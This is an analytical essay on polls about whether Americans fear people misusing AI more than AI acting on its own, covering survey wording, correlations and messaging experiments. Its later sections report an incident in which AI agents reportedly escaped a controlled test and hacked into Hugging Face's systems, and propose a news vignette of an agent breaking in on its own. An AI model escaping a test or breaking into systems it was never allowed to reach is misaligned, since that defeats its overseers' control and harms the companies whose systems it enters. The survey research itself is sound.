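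A better objection is that the worry is shallow. "Concerned about the possibility" can mean that a person thinks extinction is likely, or only that it would be very bad. When the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, roughly a quarter called extinction from AI likely, and just 6% put AI among their top two issues. A fear can be sincere even if it isn't a voting priority. Few people vote on nuclear war, though Americans have consistently rated it a more likely cause of extinction than AI. In August 2025, 55% of adult citizens picked it when YouGov (2025) let them choose up to three likely causes. Still, AI's low priority among voters suggests that most people express fear of it when asked but otherwise seldom act on that fear.

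### What people mean by human control

"Keeping AI under human control" sounds closer to the fear of autonomous AI than extinction does, because control is what people would lose. But the phrase doesn't specify which humans should have it, and some respondents may mainly want the government to take power away from the companies that build AI. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the government was going to "allow these companies to do whatever they want". When YouGov had an AI system interview people in 2026, 32% brought up the responsibility of companies.

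YouGov's April 2026 survey allows a partial test because it included separate items on oversight and corporate power. Each respondent rated a random ten of fifteen possible results of AI. The table shows a selection of the fifteen.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% |
| A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 23% |
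| The spread of political propaganda | 56% | 18% |
| An increase in the power of surveillance states | 52% | 23% |
| The concentration of power in technology companies | 46% | 28% |
| The creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| The facilitation of criminal activities | 39% | 30% |

The share of people who were very concerned about declining oversight was 11 points higher than the share who were very concerned about the power of technology companies. The gap exceeds its margin of error, which is about 6 or 7 points with roughly 730 people rating each item. Distrust of companies therefore can't be the whole reason people want humans in charge, though it may well be part of it.

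This list is also some of the best evidence that misuse does not always come first among people's fears. Worry about oversight ranked second of fifteen items by the share who were very concerned, level with propaganda and clearly ahead of weapons and crime, which are both plainly misuse. In the Clearer Thinking study, handing decisions over to AI ranked seventh of sixteen. One reason for the difference may be that "a decline of human oversight" sounds like something already happening at the bank or the benefits office, whereas "harmful weapons" is abstract.

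A decline of oversight differs somewhat from autonomous harm, because people bring it about by letting software make decisions they used to make, and the software might never hurt anyone. But the item does show that a large majority is uneasy about machines deciding without people. Another question in the survey asked whom respondents trusted more to make decisions about deadly force, and 53% chose the leaders of the American military, 3% chose the military's AI systems, 16% trusted both equally, and the rest were unsure. Technology companies were not an option, so a dislike of them is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

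The most natural explanation is that people doubt AI's judgement. In the same survey, 64% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. People with this doubt have a reason to fear autonomous AI, but they may fear a stupid or callous mistake more than a system that turns against its makers. Both count as autonomous harm, so these polls don't necessarily show that the public worries about superintelligence.

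### The few questions that name an AI acting alone

Very few of the questions behind this case mention an AI system that does harm by itself.

| Question | Source | Result | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models acting on their own to harm people | CBS News | most worried | AI acting alone |
| Autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity | Quinnipiac University Poll | 33% chose it over misuse | AI acting alone |
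| AI causing the end of the human race | YouGov | 45% concerned | no cause |
| Advanced AI destroying humanity | The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll | 63% saw at least a moderate risk | no cause |
| Future AI systems threatening human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% concerned | no cause |
| Government keeping AI under human control | Labow | about 80% thought it highly important | a goal, with no particular harm |
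| A decline of human oversight | YouGov | 80% concerned | fewer decisions by people |

Advocates of this view sometimes also cite questions about what AI will be able to do, such as Pew's item on whether AI will think on its own. In April 2026, 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. About 40% thought that AI systems had developed consciousness or would probably or definitely do so. These are beliefs about capability, and a person can hold any of them without fearing AI.

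The CBS item is therefore the only separate rating of fear that specifies an AI acting alone. It is good evidence that a majority have this fear, and Quinnipiac's 33% independently indicates that at least about a third do. But CBS asked its question in a month full of news about runaway agents, and there is no earlier wave to compare it with. YouGov's extinction series doesn't resolve this, because we don't know how its respondents thought extinction would happen. Pollsters could find out fairly cheaply by asking everyone who says they are concerned about extinction how they think it would happen.

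## The case that the answer depends on the question

Many people who feel uneasy about AI may never have decided whether criminals or runaway machines trouble them more. On the third reading of the polls, they express the same unease as a fear of misuse when asked about scams and as a fear of autonomous AI when asked about extinction. If this reading is right, changing the format of a question should change which fear comes out ahead, and people who score high on one worry should usually score high on the other.

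The two direct comparisons from September 2026 offer little support for the view that the answer depends on the question, because misuse led both when respondents had to choose between the two dangers and when they rated each one separately. Open questions are a harder test because they give respondents no list of dangers to react to.

### Answers in people's own words

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults from its probability panel. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. A follow-up question, given to half the sample, asked 1,515 people for their main reason for this rating. In their answers, 27% wrote about AI eroding human abilities and connections, 18% about the accuracy of information and 17% about human control of AI (Pew Research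 Center, 2025). Only 11% wrote about people using AI for bad purposes, such as scams and hacking.

Control therefore led misuse by 6 points, the reverse of the order in the September 2026 polls. The gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The control category is broader than fear of autonomous AI, though. It combines answers about AI taking over (9%) with answers about a lack of control over AI (8%), and some of the latter are about governments. One man in his sixties wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he meant control at the level of policy. But she also said that a notable share of the open answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, both films about machines that turn on people.

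Earlier questions in a survey may affect answers even to an open question. A few minutes before Pew Research Center (2025) asked people why they rated the risks of AI as high, it had asked how important it was to be able to tell AI-made pictures from real ones, how much control they had over AI in their lives, and how worried they were that people would become less able to do things on their own. These topics closely match the three most common reasons people gave for their rating. None of the earlier questions mentioned crime or any other misuse. Pew presumably chose the topics because they already mattered to people, so the match doesn't prove that the earlier questions influenced the answers. Since everyone got these questions, nobody can measure their effect.

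Civiqs similarly asked people between April and August 2025, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" It used AI to help sort 4,565 answers and assigned each person to one category, based on the concern they expressed most strongly. Misinformation and mistakes came first with 21%, followed by malicious use (14%), lack of control and regulation (12%), dependence on AI (11%), deepfakes and identity fraud (8%), and AI becoming autonomous (8%). Many answers in that last category mentioned *The Terminator*.

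The word "unsafe" may have made people think of a faulty product. In Pew's survey, at most 9% wrote about AI's mistakes or the spread of misinformation, less than half the share in the Civiqs category. Pew could count one answer in several categories, which should have raised its figure. The surveys overlapped in time, so a change in public opinion can't explain much of the difference. However, Pew asked its question only of people who already rated the risks as high.

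The comparison between the two fears depends even more on how the pollster groups the answers. The table shows four groupings. In it, "Deepfakes" stands for both Pew's category on telling what is real and the Civiqs category on impersonation and fraud.

| Counted as misuse | Counted as autonomous harm | Pew Research Center | Civiqs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actors | AI taking over | 11% to 9% | 14% to 8% |
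| Bad actors, deepfakes | AI taking over | 22% to 9% | 22% to 8% |
| Bad actors | AI taking over, lack of control | 11% to 17% | 14% to 20% |
| Bad actors, deepfakes | AI taking over, lack of control | 22% to 17% | 22% to 20% |

Pew's 22% is an upper limit, because some people probably mentioned both bad actors and deepfakes. Even so, the same answers can put misuse 13 or 14 points ahead or 6 points behind, depending on how they are grouped. The first row is the strictest comparison because it leaves out answers that don't clearly express either fear. Misuse leads in that row in both surveys, though Pew's 2-point gap could be due to chance. The apparent reversal in Pew's results therefore comes in large part from how broad one category is.

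Open answers also produce much lower figures than ratings do. Pew's 17% for control and 11% for misuse apply only to people who rated the risks as high, so about 10% of all adults volunteered a concern about control and about 6% volunteered misuse. When CBS News named each danger, a majority worried about both. People who write down one reason have probably left out several others.

Longer interviews let people raise more concerns. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI system interview 1,184 American adults, asking each up to twelve questions. The interview began by inviting them to imagine speaking to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. One in five raised long-term existential risk, more than twice the 8% in the Civiqs category on autonomous AI. Those who did returned to it almost six times each on average. However, the interviews covered only people willing to chat with an AI, and YouGov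 doesn't present them as representative.

YouGov's categories also mix the two fears. Its theme of existential risk includes AI "being weaponized", which people would presumably do, while its theme of misuse includes preventing self-harm, which can involve a chatbot and a vulnerable user but no criminal. On a ten-point scale of how positively people spoke, existential risk scored 2.5 and misuse 3.1. Both were among the most negative themes, which could reflect either a single unease or two separate fears.

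### When AI has to compete with other threats

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. It recruited 2,444 adults online and used a statistical model to estimate the views of the whole population. About 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which came last of the five named causes, behind climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic. But in a YouGov poll the same month, nearly half the public said they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

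| Question in April 2023 | Pollster | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the likeliest cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to cause extinction, at any time | YouGov | 44% |
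| At least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction | YouGov | 46% |

The highest figure is more than ten times the lowest. Differences between the samples may explain a little of this, but the questions also differ in meaning, and one person could count towards three of the five rows without contradicting themselves. For example, someone might expect AI to become very dangerous in forty years but think a nuclear war is more likely. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its question, but the spread doesn't show that people have no real opinion.

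The 4% includes only people who ranked AI first. If every American thought nuclear war was slightly more likely than AI to end humanity, AI would score zero on this question, however much people feared it. The same limit applies to the 2026 finding that a third of adults chose autonomous agents over misuse.

A question that doesn't force a choice can make AI look far more prominent. Rethink Priorities also asked people about a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Of those surveyed, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. People can accept AI as one priority among several without thinking it is the greatest danger.

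When Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, 36% of those who disagreed wrote that other problems mattered more, often naming nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Some seemed to object to the comparison itself, including one who wrote that AI wasn't "inherently good" but that putting it on the same scale as world crises was unfair. Some of these people might have agreed with a milder statement without changing what they thought of AI.

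Rethink Priorities also found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Because respondents may have played down a fear that sounds odd, Rethink Priorities also asked them to guess how many other people thought AI extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who thought so themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their own views, or people may simply overestimate how worried others are.

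### The wording test of April 2023

Two YouGov polls taken days apart provide the best evidence against the third reading. In the first, the extinction question followed one about AI becoming more intelligent than people and another about pausing AI research, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that these earlier questions had made respondents more worried, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April 2023.

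The survey dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to later. Respondents first considered how likely humanity was to end within various periods, from any cause. They then rated AI alongside eight other possible causes. Only those who thought extinction from AI was possible were asked how concerned they were. About 10% called extinction from AI impossible.

The result hardly changed, with 46% of respondents in both polls at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction. If people were only reacting to the earlier questions, removing two alarming ones and adding an option to call extinction from AI impossible should have lowered the figure. This is good evidence that the concern doesn't depend on one particular set of preceding questions.

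But the test changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing a warning about profound risks may have made people less worried, while asking several questions about the end of humanity may have made them more worried. YouGov also compared two separate samples instead of randomly assigning one sample to two questionnaires. The second poll had 1,000 people, so it could easily have missed a true change of 3 or 4 points. YouGov randomised the wording of only one question, on a pause, and support ranged from 57% to 61% across the versions.

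The test also couldn't detect whether wording shifts people from one fear to the other, because neither poll specified how AI would end the human race. YouGov showed that the order of questions made little difference to how concerned people were, but didn't measure what they were concerned about.

Other answers in the second poll suggest that naming specific dangers greatly affects how much concern people report. Before seeing any list, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending from any cause. After seeing the nine causes, 83% were that concerned about at least one of them. So at least 40% of respondents were concerned about a specific cause of extinction but had not been concerned about extinction in general. YouGov treats this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. The examples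 may also have made extinction easier to imagine.

If naming a danger has this effect on both fears, a poll that names only misuse or only autonomous AI will find widespread fear of whichever one it names. This supports part of the third reading, but it doesn't explain why misuse comes first when a pollster names both.

The way a survey describes AI might also influence which danger people imagine. Rethink Priorities compared its results with those of a January 2023 Monmouth University survey, which described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Monmouth found that 9% of adults expected more good than harm from AI and 41% expected more harm than good. Rethink Priorities, which didn't use that description, found that 48% expected more good and 31% expected more harm. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's phrase may have led people to picture a hostile machine.

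Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options, which probably drew some people away from the middle. But extra options on both sides should, if anything, have raised the share expecting harm, and that share was 10 points lower. The samples and dates differed too, so the phrase is only a plausible explanation for part of the gap.

### Separating who acts from when and how badly

Survey questions about misuse tend to describe familiar harms that already happen and hurt a limited number of people, while questions about autonomous AI tend to describe a future event that would hurt everyone and is unlike anything respondents have experienced. The scams and superintelligence in the Clearer Thinking study differed in this way.

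Nothing about the two fears requires this pattern. Each can be about a harm of any size.

| Harm | People use AI to cause it | AI causes it on its own |
|---|---|---|
| A family loses its savings | A fraudster clones a relative's voice | A banking agent sends the money to the wrong account |
| A city loses electricity for a week | Hackers use AI to break into the grid | An AI system running the grid shuts it down |
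| Most of humanity dies | Terrorists release a virus they designed with AI | An AI system that nobody can switch off seizes food and power supplies |

When surveys compare the top of the middle column with the bottom of the right-hand one, their results reflect differences in size and timing as well as whether a human or an AI acts. Quinnipiac's forced-choice question avoided the difference in size, and more respondents still chose misuse, but it didn't control for how familiar the two dangers were.

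Timing influences answers. In the Rethink Priorities poll, extending the period from 10 to 50 years raised the share who thought AI extinction at least moderately likely by 13 percentage points. Among people who disagreed with the extinction statement, about 22% explained that AI was not a threat yet. One pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. These people might fear autonomous AI as much as misuse if they thought both dangers were equally close. Others who disagreed with the statement still thought AI was dangerous, but because of how people would use it. One of them feared governments using AI on their own people more than any rogue system.

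Rankings also depend on whether a question asks about likelihood or concern. In YouGov's second poll, AI ranked seventh of the nine causes by likelihood but fifth by concern. One of the causes it overtook was an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but only 42% were concerned about.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) dealt with both problems. In October 2023, they asked 396 American registered voters about 18 possible harms from advanced AI, all set in "the next decade or two". Respondents rated each harm's likelihood and impact separately. They considered existential harms, such as the collapse of civilisation, much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as job disruption and loss of privacy, but much more damaging. The AI experts in the study did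 the same. Existential harms could therefore rank near the bottom or the top of a poll, depending on whether it asked about likelihood or impact.

Two of the 18 harms are nearly a matched pair. In one, terrorists use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon and attack a large number of civilians. In the other, an AI system that people rely on for public safety malfunctions and causes significant loss of life. Both kill many people within the same period. But a biological weapon is frightening whoever uses it, so a difference between the two ratings could have more than one cause.

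A better pair would keep every word the same except those that identify who acts:

- How worried are you that, within the next five years, **a person will use an AI system to** cut off electricity to a large American city for a week?
- How worried are you that, within the next five years, **an AI system acting on its own will** cut off electricity to a large American city for a week?

Each respondent should get only one version, chosen at random, so that nobody adjusts one answer to fit the other. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would then come from who acts. People might still find one event more likely, but that belief about the two actors would be part of what the pollster wants to know. Separate questions on likelihood and impact would show how much of the difference this belief explains.

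The three readings predict different results. If people fear human misuse more, the first version should worry more people than the second, and similar pairs about a family's savings or human extinction should give the same result. If the usual order comes from timing and size, the gap between the versions should almost disappear. If fear of autonomous AI is widespread, the second version should worry a large share of people even if the first worries more.

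With a design effect of 1.6, each version of the question would need about 1,230 respondents for a 5-point difference to exceed its margin of error. A survey of about 2,500 adults, half the size of Pew's, could therefore test two versions, though a larger sample would be less likely to miss a real difference of that size. None of the surveys described so far has included such a pair.

### Whether the two worries rise and fall together

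If both fears come from one general unease, people who worry a lot about misuse should also worry a lot about autonomous AI. The Clearer Thinking study found something like this. The correlation between concerns averaged 0.48, and one dominant factor accounted for about half of the variation. Part of that factor may reflect some people's habit of choosing high ratings for everything.

A Spanish study offers weaker support. In *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Arees, Guntín and colleagues (2025) tested a standard set of statements about AI on 644 people recruited through social networks. A model with two factors, one for positive attitudes and one for negative ones, fitted the answers far better than a model with a single factor. People answered the negative statements, which included one about AI being used to spy on people,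 in a consistent way. Their combined score on these statements correlated at 0.80 with a separate measure of fear of AI. But the researchers didn't test whether the negative statements would split further into misuse and autonomous harm, so the study shows only that concerns about AI tend to go together.

Rethink Priorities examined which beliefs best predicted people's everyday worry about AI. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was the strongest predictor, followed by expecting extinction and then expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. A general expectation of harm seems to matter more than any particular scenario. Rethink Priorities adds that the question about harm and good may have predicted worry best simply because it covers every possible concern, including job losses.

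Gruetzemacher and colleagues provide the best evidence that the fears are partly separate. Among voters, ratings of the damage from a terrorist attack with biological or chemical weapons correlated at 0.71 with ratings for an attack with AI weapons and at 0.60 with ratings for cyberattacks. Ratings for an AI system taking over government correlated at 0.74 with those for civilisational collapse and at 0.66 with those for extinction. The researchers list no correlation above 0.5 between a misuse risk and an existential risk. If one general unease explained all the ratings, correlations within the two groups wouldn't be higher than those between them.

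Similar wording probably explains some of this, since two of the misuse questions mention terrorists. The existential and misuse groups differ in the size of the harm as well as in who causes it. When judging likelihood, voters connected the groups indirectly. They tended to give misuse similar ratings to geopolitical dangers, such as a war between the United States and China, and to give geopolitical dangers similar ratings to catastrophes.

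*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) argues that population averages can conceal groups who combine their concerns about AI in quite different ways. A sample in which the two worries usually go together could still include a small group that fears only machines and another that fears only criminals.

Even a fairly strong correlation leaves room for such people. If two ratings follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the share of people who are above average on one and below average on the other is

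1/2 − arcsin(*r*)/π.

If the correlation between worry about misuse and worry about autonomous harm is close to 0.48, the average correlation in the Clearer Thinking study, about 34% of the public is more worried than average about one and less worried than average about the other. This group leans clearly towards one fear relative to other people, and changing the question format is less likely to reverse their answers. The rest are above average on both worries or below average on both, and question wording probably has more influence on which danger they choose.

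## Whether warnings and incidents raise one fear or both

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI system escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. Readers will probably worry more about autonomous AI, at least for a while. The three readings of the polls suggest different effects on their worry about misuse.

If people put misuse first because they have only so much worry to share out and criminals get most of it, the report should move some of that worry from criminals to machines. If autonomous AI is a fear in its own right, worry about machines should grow while worry about criminals stays where it was. If both fears express one general unease, the report should raise both. None of the readings strictly requires its prediction, since a person can rank misuse first and still become more afraid of everything. But the predictions differ enough to be worth testing, and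 a simple ratio separates them:

spillover = change in worry about misuse / change in worry about autonomous AI.

| Response to a report about a rogue AI system | Worry about autonomous AI | Worry about misuse | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry moves from criminals to machines | rises | falls | below 0 |
| Only worry about machines grows | rises | stays the same | 0 |
| Both worries grow | rises | rises | above 0 |

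To measure whether a warning raises one fear or both, researchers need a separate rating of each fear, and they need to decide at random who gets the warning. Repeating a forced-choice question would not be enough. More people would choose autonomous agents if worry moved from criminals to machines, or if only worry about machines grew. If both worries grew, the share choosing autonomous agents could rise or fall.

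### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. They ran three experiments in 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and let nobody take part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

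In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would look true by chance.

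| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
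| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem slightly more possible. A change of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harm mostly rose too. Where the scales match, they rose roughly half to two thirds as much, which would be a spillover of 0.5 to 0.6, but only the first study's increase in immediate harm ratings is clearly different from zero.

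In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just misses the usual threshold for significance. The third study found a small rise instead. The gap between the two estimates is larger than chance would usually produce, so differences between the studies may have contributed. Half of the second study's participants were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind, whereas people in the third study rated them all. Averaging the two estimates gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which is small enough to be chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right, though they haven't ruled out a slight effect.

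A factor analysis showed that participants distinguished existential from immediate risks, and participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely. The headlines seem to have shifted opinions about both kinds of risk in the same direction, but by different amounts.

Hoes and Gilardi's two kinds of harm differ more in timing than in who causes them. They describe existential risk as AI eluding human control, which is close to autonomous harm. Their immediate risks include deepfake pornography, which people make on purpose, but also biased decisions, which can happen without anyone intending them. The experiments therefore show that a warning about the distant future doesn't crowd out concern about the present, but not whether a warning about autonomous AI crowds out concern about human misuse. Hoes and Gilardi also asked what AI could do and how much it would matter, and a person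 can think a harm is possible without fearing it.

### Other warnings

In the experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't, was about 147,000 for the view of society and 37 for safety testing.

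It is unclear whether the reading changed people's worry about losing control of AI, the outcome closest to autonomous harm. The survey used different statements to measure this worry before and after the reading, which probably made a change harder to detect.

Participants also ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for harm AI caused in short scenarios. The data favoured no change in the blame on users, by a factor of 4.8, and on developers, by a factor of 3.3. Participants might have blamed both less if the articles had persuaded them to see AI as an independent actor. The result is some evidence that a frightening text can make people's general view of AI more negative without changing whom they hold responsible. Still, some of the scenarios were mild (in one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours), and blame for a chatbot's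 error may have little to do with fear of a catastrophe.

The other 718 participants were in something closer to a test of whether it matters if the software or the company is described as acting. Some read that recommendation systems are "smart engines" that strongly influence what people buy, while others read that "companies use them to strongly influence" those purchases. The data favoured no difference between the two groups in worry about losing control or in how much they blamed the AI. But the passages were neutral descriptions of things like online shopping, so both versions gave readers little to fear.

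People who know little about the subject may react more strongly to a warning. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave the talk, and Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

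Of the 15 people who had already heard a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and nobody raised it. These groups are very small, and there was no comparison audience. The people in them had chosen to spend an evening on the topic, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. The survey had no question on misuse, so it can't show whether that fear changed too.

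Campaigners have tested messages about both dangers, but with a method that can't detect two fears growing together. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. They wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction drew modest interest, and those about existential risk came last.

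If weapons stand for misuse and existential risk for autonomous AI, misuse did better, as in most of the polls. But the scores come from a forced choice, so they compare the 18 messages with each other and don't measure how much any of them frightened people. People may also be worried by a danger but find the message unconvincing because it doesn't suggest anything they could do about it.

### A real incident as a warning

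A real case leaves less room for doubt than a warning about what AI might do. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a controlled test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that people share online. Neither company knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

The opinion research firm Engagious was testing messages in favour of AI safety rules at the time. Groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to a script and registered their reactions on a dial. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In late July, the script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this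 fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described the Hugging Face incident instead, and both liberals and conservatives took the catastrophic risks more seriously. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

The August script then turned to three future dangers: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself. Engagious found that participants no longer dismissed these "future problems" as scaremongering. The first two are misuse, so a story about a machine acting alone may have made misuse more believable as well. Such spillover would make some sense, because an AI agent that can break into a company without being told to could also do it on a criminal's instructions.

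This is only a hint, however. Engagious reports on the three dangers together, so participants may have changed their minds about just one of them. The August script also included other changes, such as replacing a line about AI making people dumber with one about it being dehumanising. It mentioned Hollywood, too, which may be why participants started bringing up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. And participants weren't randomly assigned to the two scripts, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade to begin with.

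### An experiment that would vary only the actor

None of these studies gives some people a warning about misuse, gives others an equivalent warning about autonomous AI, and then measures both fears. One survey of AI experts comes close. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants read one of four randomly assigned texts. One, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was about the difficulty of making AI pursue what people want. The baseline text was a magazine article about blocking malicious use of AI. But that article offers a solution to misuse while Russell's text warns of a problem, so a difference between the two groups could come from the tone of the texts. Experts may also react differently from the public, as the Harvard audience suggests.

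Clearer Thinking's randomly assigned descriptions don't help here either, because the longer version explained all sixteen concerns to the same people.

The Hugging Face incident would make good material for a proper test. Researchers could write a short news report in which an AI agent breaks into a company and copies private files, and randomly divide people into three groups:

- One group reads that **criminals had ordered** the agent to do it.
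- Another reads that the agent did it **on its own, during a test**.
- A control group reads a report of the same length about something unrelated to AI.

Everyone would then rate, in random order, their worry about people using AI to do harm and about AI doing harm on its own. The reports shown to the first two groups would differ only in the actor, as in the matched questions about a power cut. Comparing each group with the control group would show whether its report raised both worries or only one, and so whether spillover runs in both directions. It may not, because news of a rogue agent shows that AI is capable, which is relevant to misuse, while news of a criminal using AI doesn't suggest that a machine would act alone.

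The experiment would have to be fairly large. If a report about a rogue agent raised worry about misuse by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, the size of the smaller rise in Hoes and Gilardi's third study, researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group, or roughly 4,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting it. This assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasts, which most of the studies so far could not show because they measured opinion within minutes of the warning.

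### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

The events of 2026 were a cruder, nationwide version of this experiment. The agents' escape was followed by a series of warnings in September. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and Amodei called for a slowdown. Musk and Altman endorsed the call, Landymore reports. If these events frightened people, polls that asked the same question before and after should show it.

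| Question | Pollster | Earlier | Later | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | about 5 points |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | about 4 points |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% (February–March) | 39.5% (June–July) | about 5 points |

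The poll results hardly changed. The two-point fall in the Quinnipiac University Poll is well within the margin of error, assuming the September sample was about as large as March's. A true rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. The three-point rise that Reuters reports could also be due to chance, although it took the figure to its highest level since the series began in March. The August poll was probably taken after the Hugging Face story broke. If so, the rise would reflect the September warnings more than the incident.

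The large change in Quinnipiac's series came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Over the same period, the share expecting more harm than good in education rose by 10 points, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 14. Some of the rise in the daily life figure came from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18% to 11%. Among people who did have an opinion, 54% expected more harm in April 2025, 62% in March 2026 and 61% in September.

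So Americans had become more negative about AI months before any agent escaped. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes became less positive in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race was already rising in 2025. Someone who compared only April 2025 with September 2026 would find a nine-point rise in pessimism and might easily attribute it to rogue agents.

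The incidents may still have had an effect, because none of the three questions measures either fear. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and a person can come to fear a rogue superintelligence while still expecting AI to help with the shopping. Reuters and Annenberg asked about AI's overall impact, which includes jobs and schools. CBS News and Quinnipiac have polls that do mention an AI acting alone, but those polls have no earlier wave to compare with.

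News of the incident may also have reached too few people to noticeably change a national figure. Most of Engagious' participants were unaware of it in August. If a third of adults had heard of it and pessimism rose by 10 points among them, the national figure would rise by about 3 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance in a normal poll. The September warnings did reach many people, since 69% in the Reuters poll said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development.

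### Why the timing can't identify the cause

Even a large, well-measured change between two polls wouldn't show what caused it, because the change combines the effect of the event in question with sampling error and the effects of everything else that happened in between.

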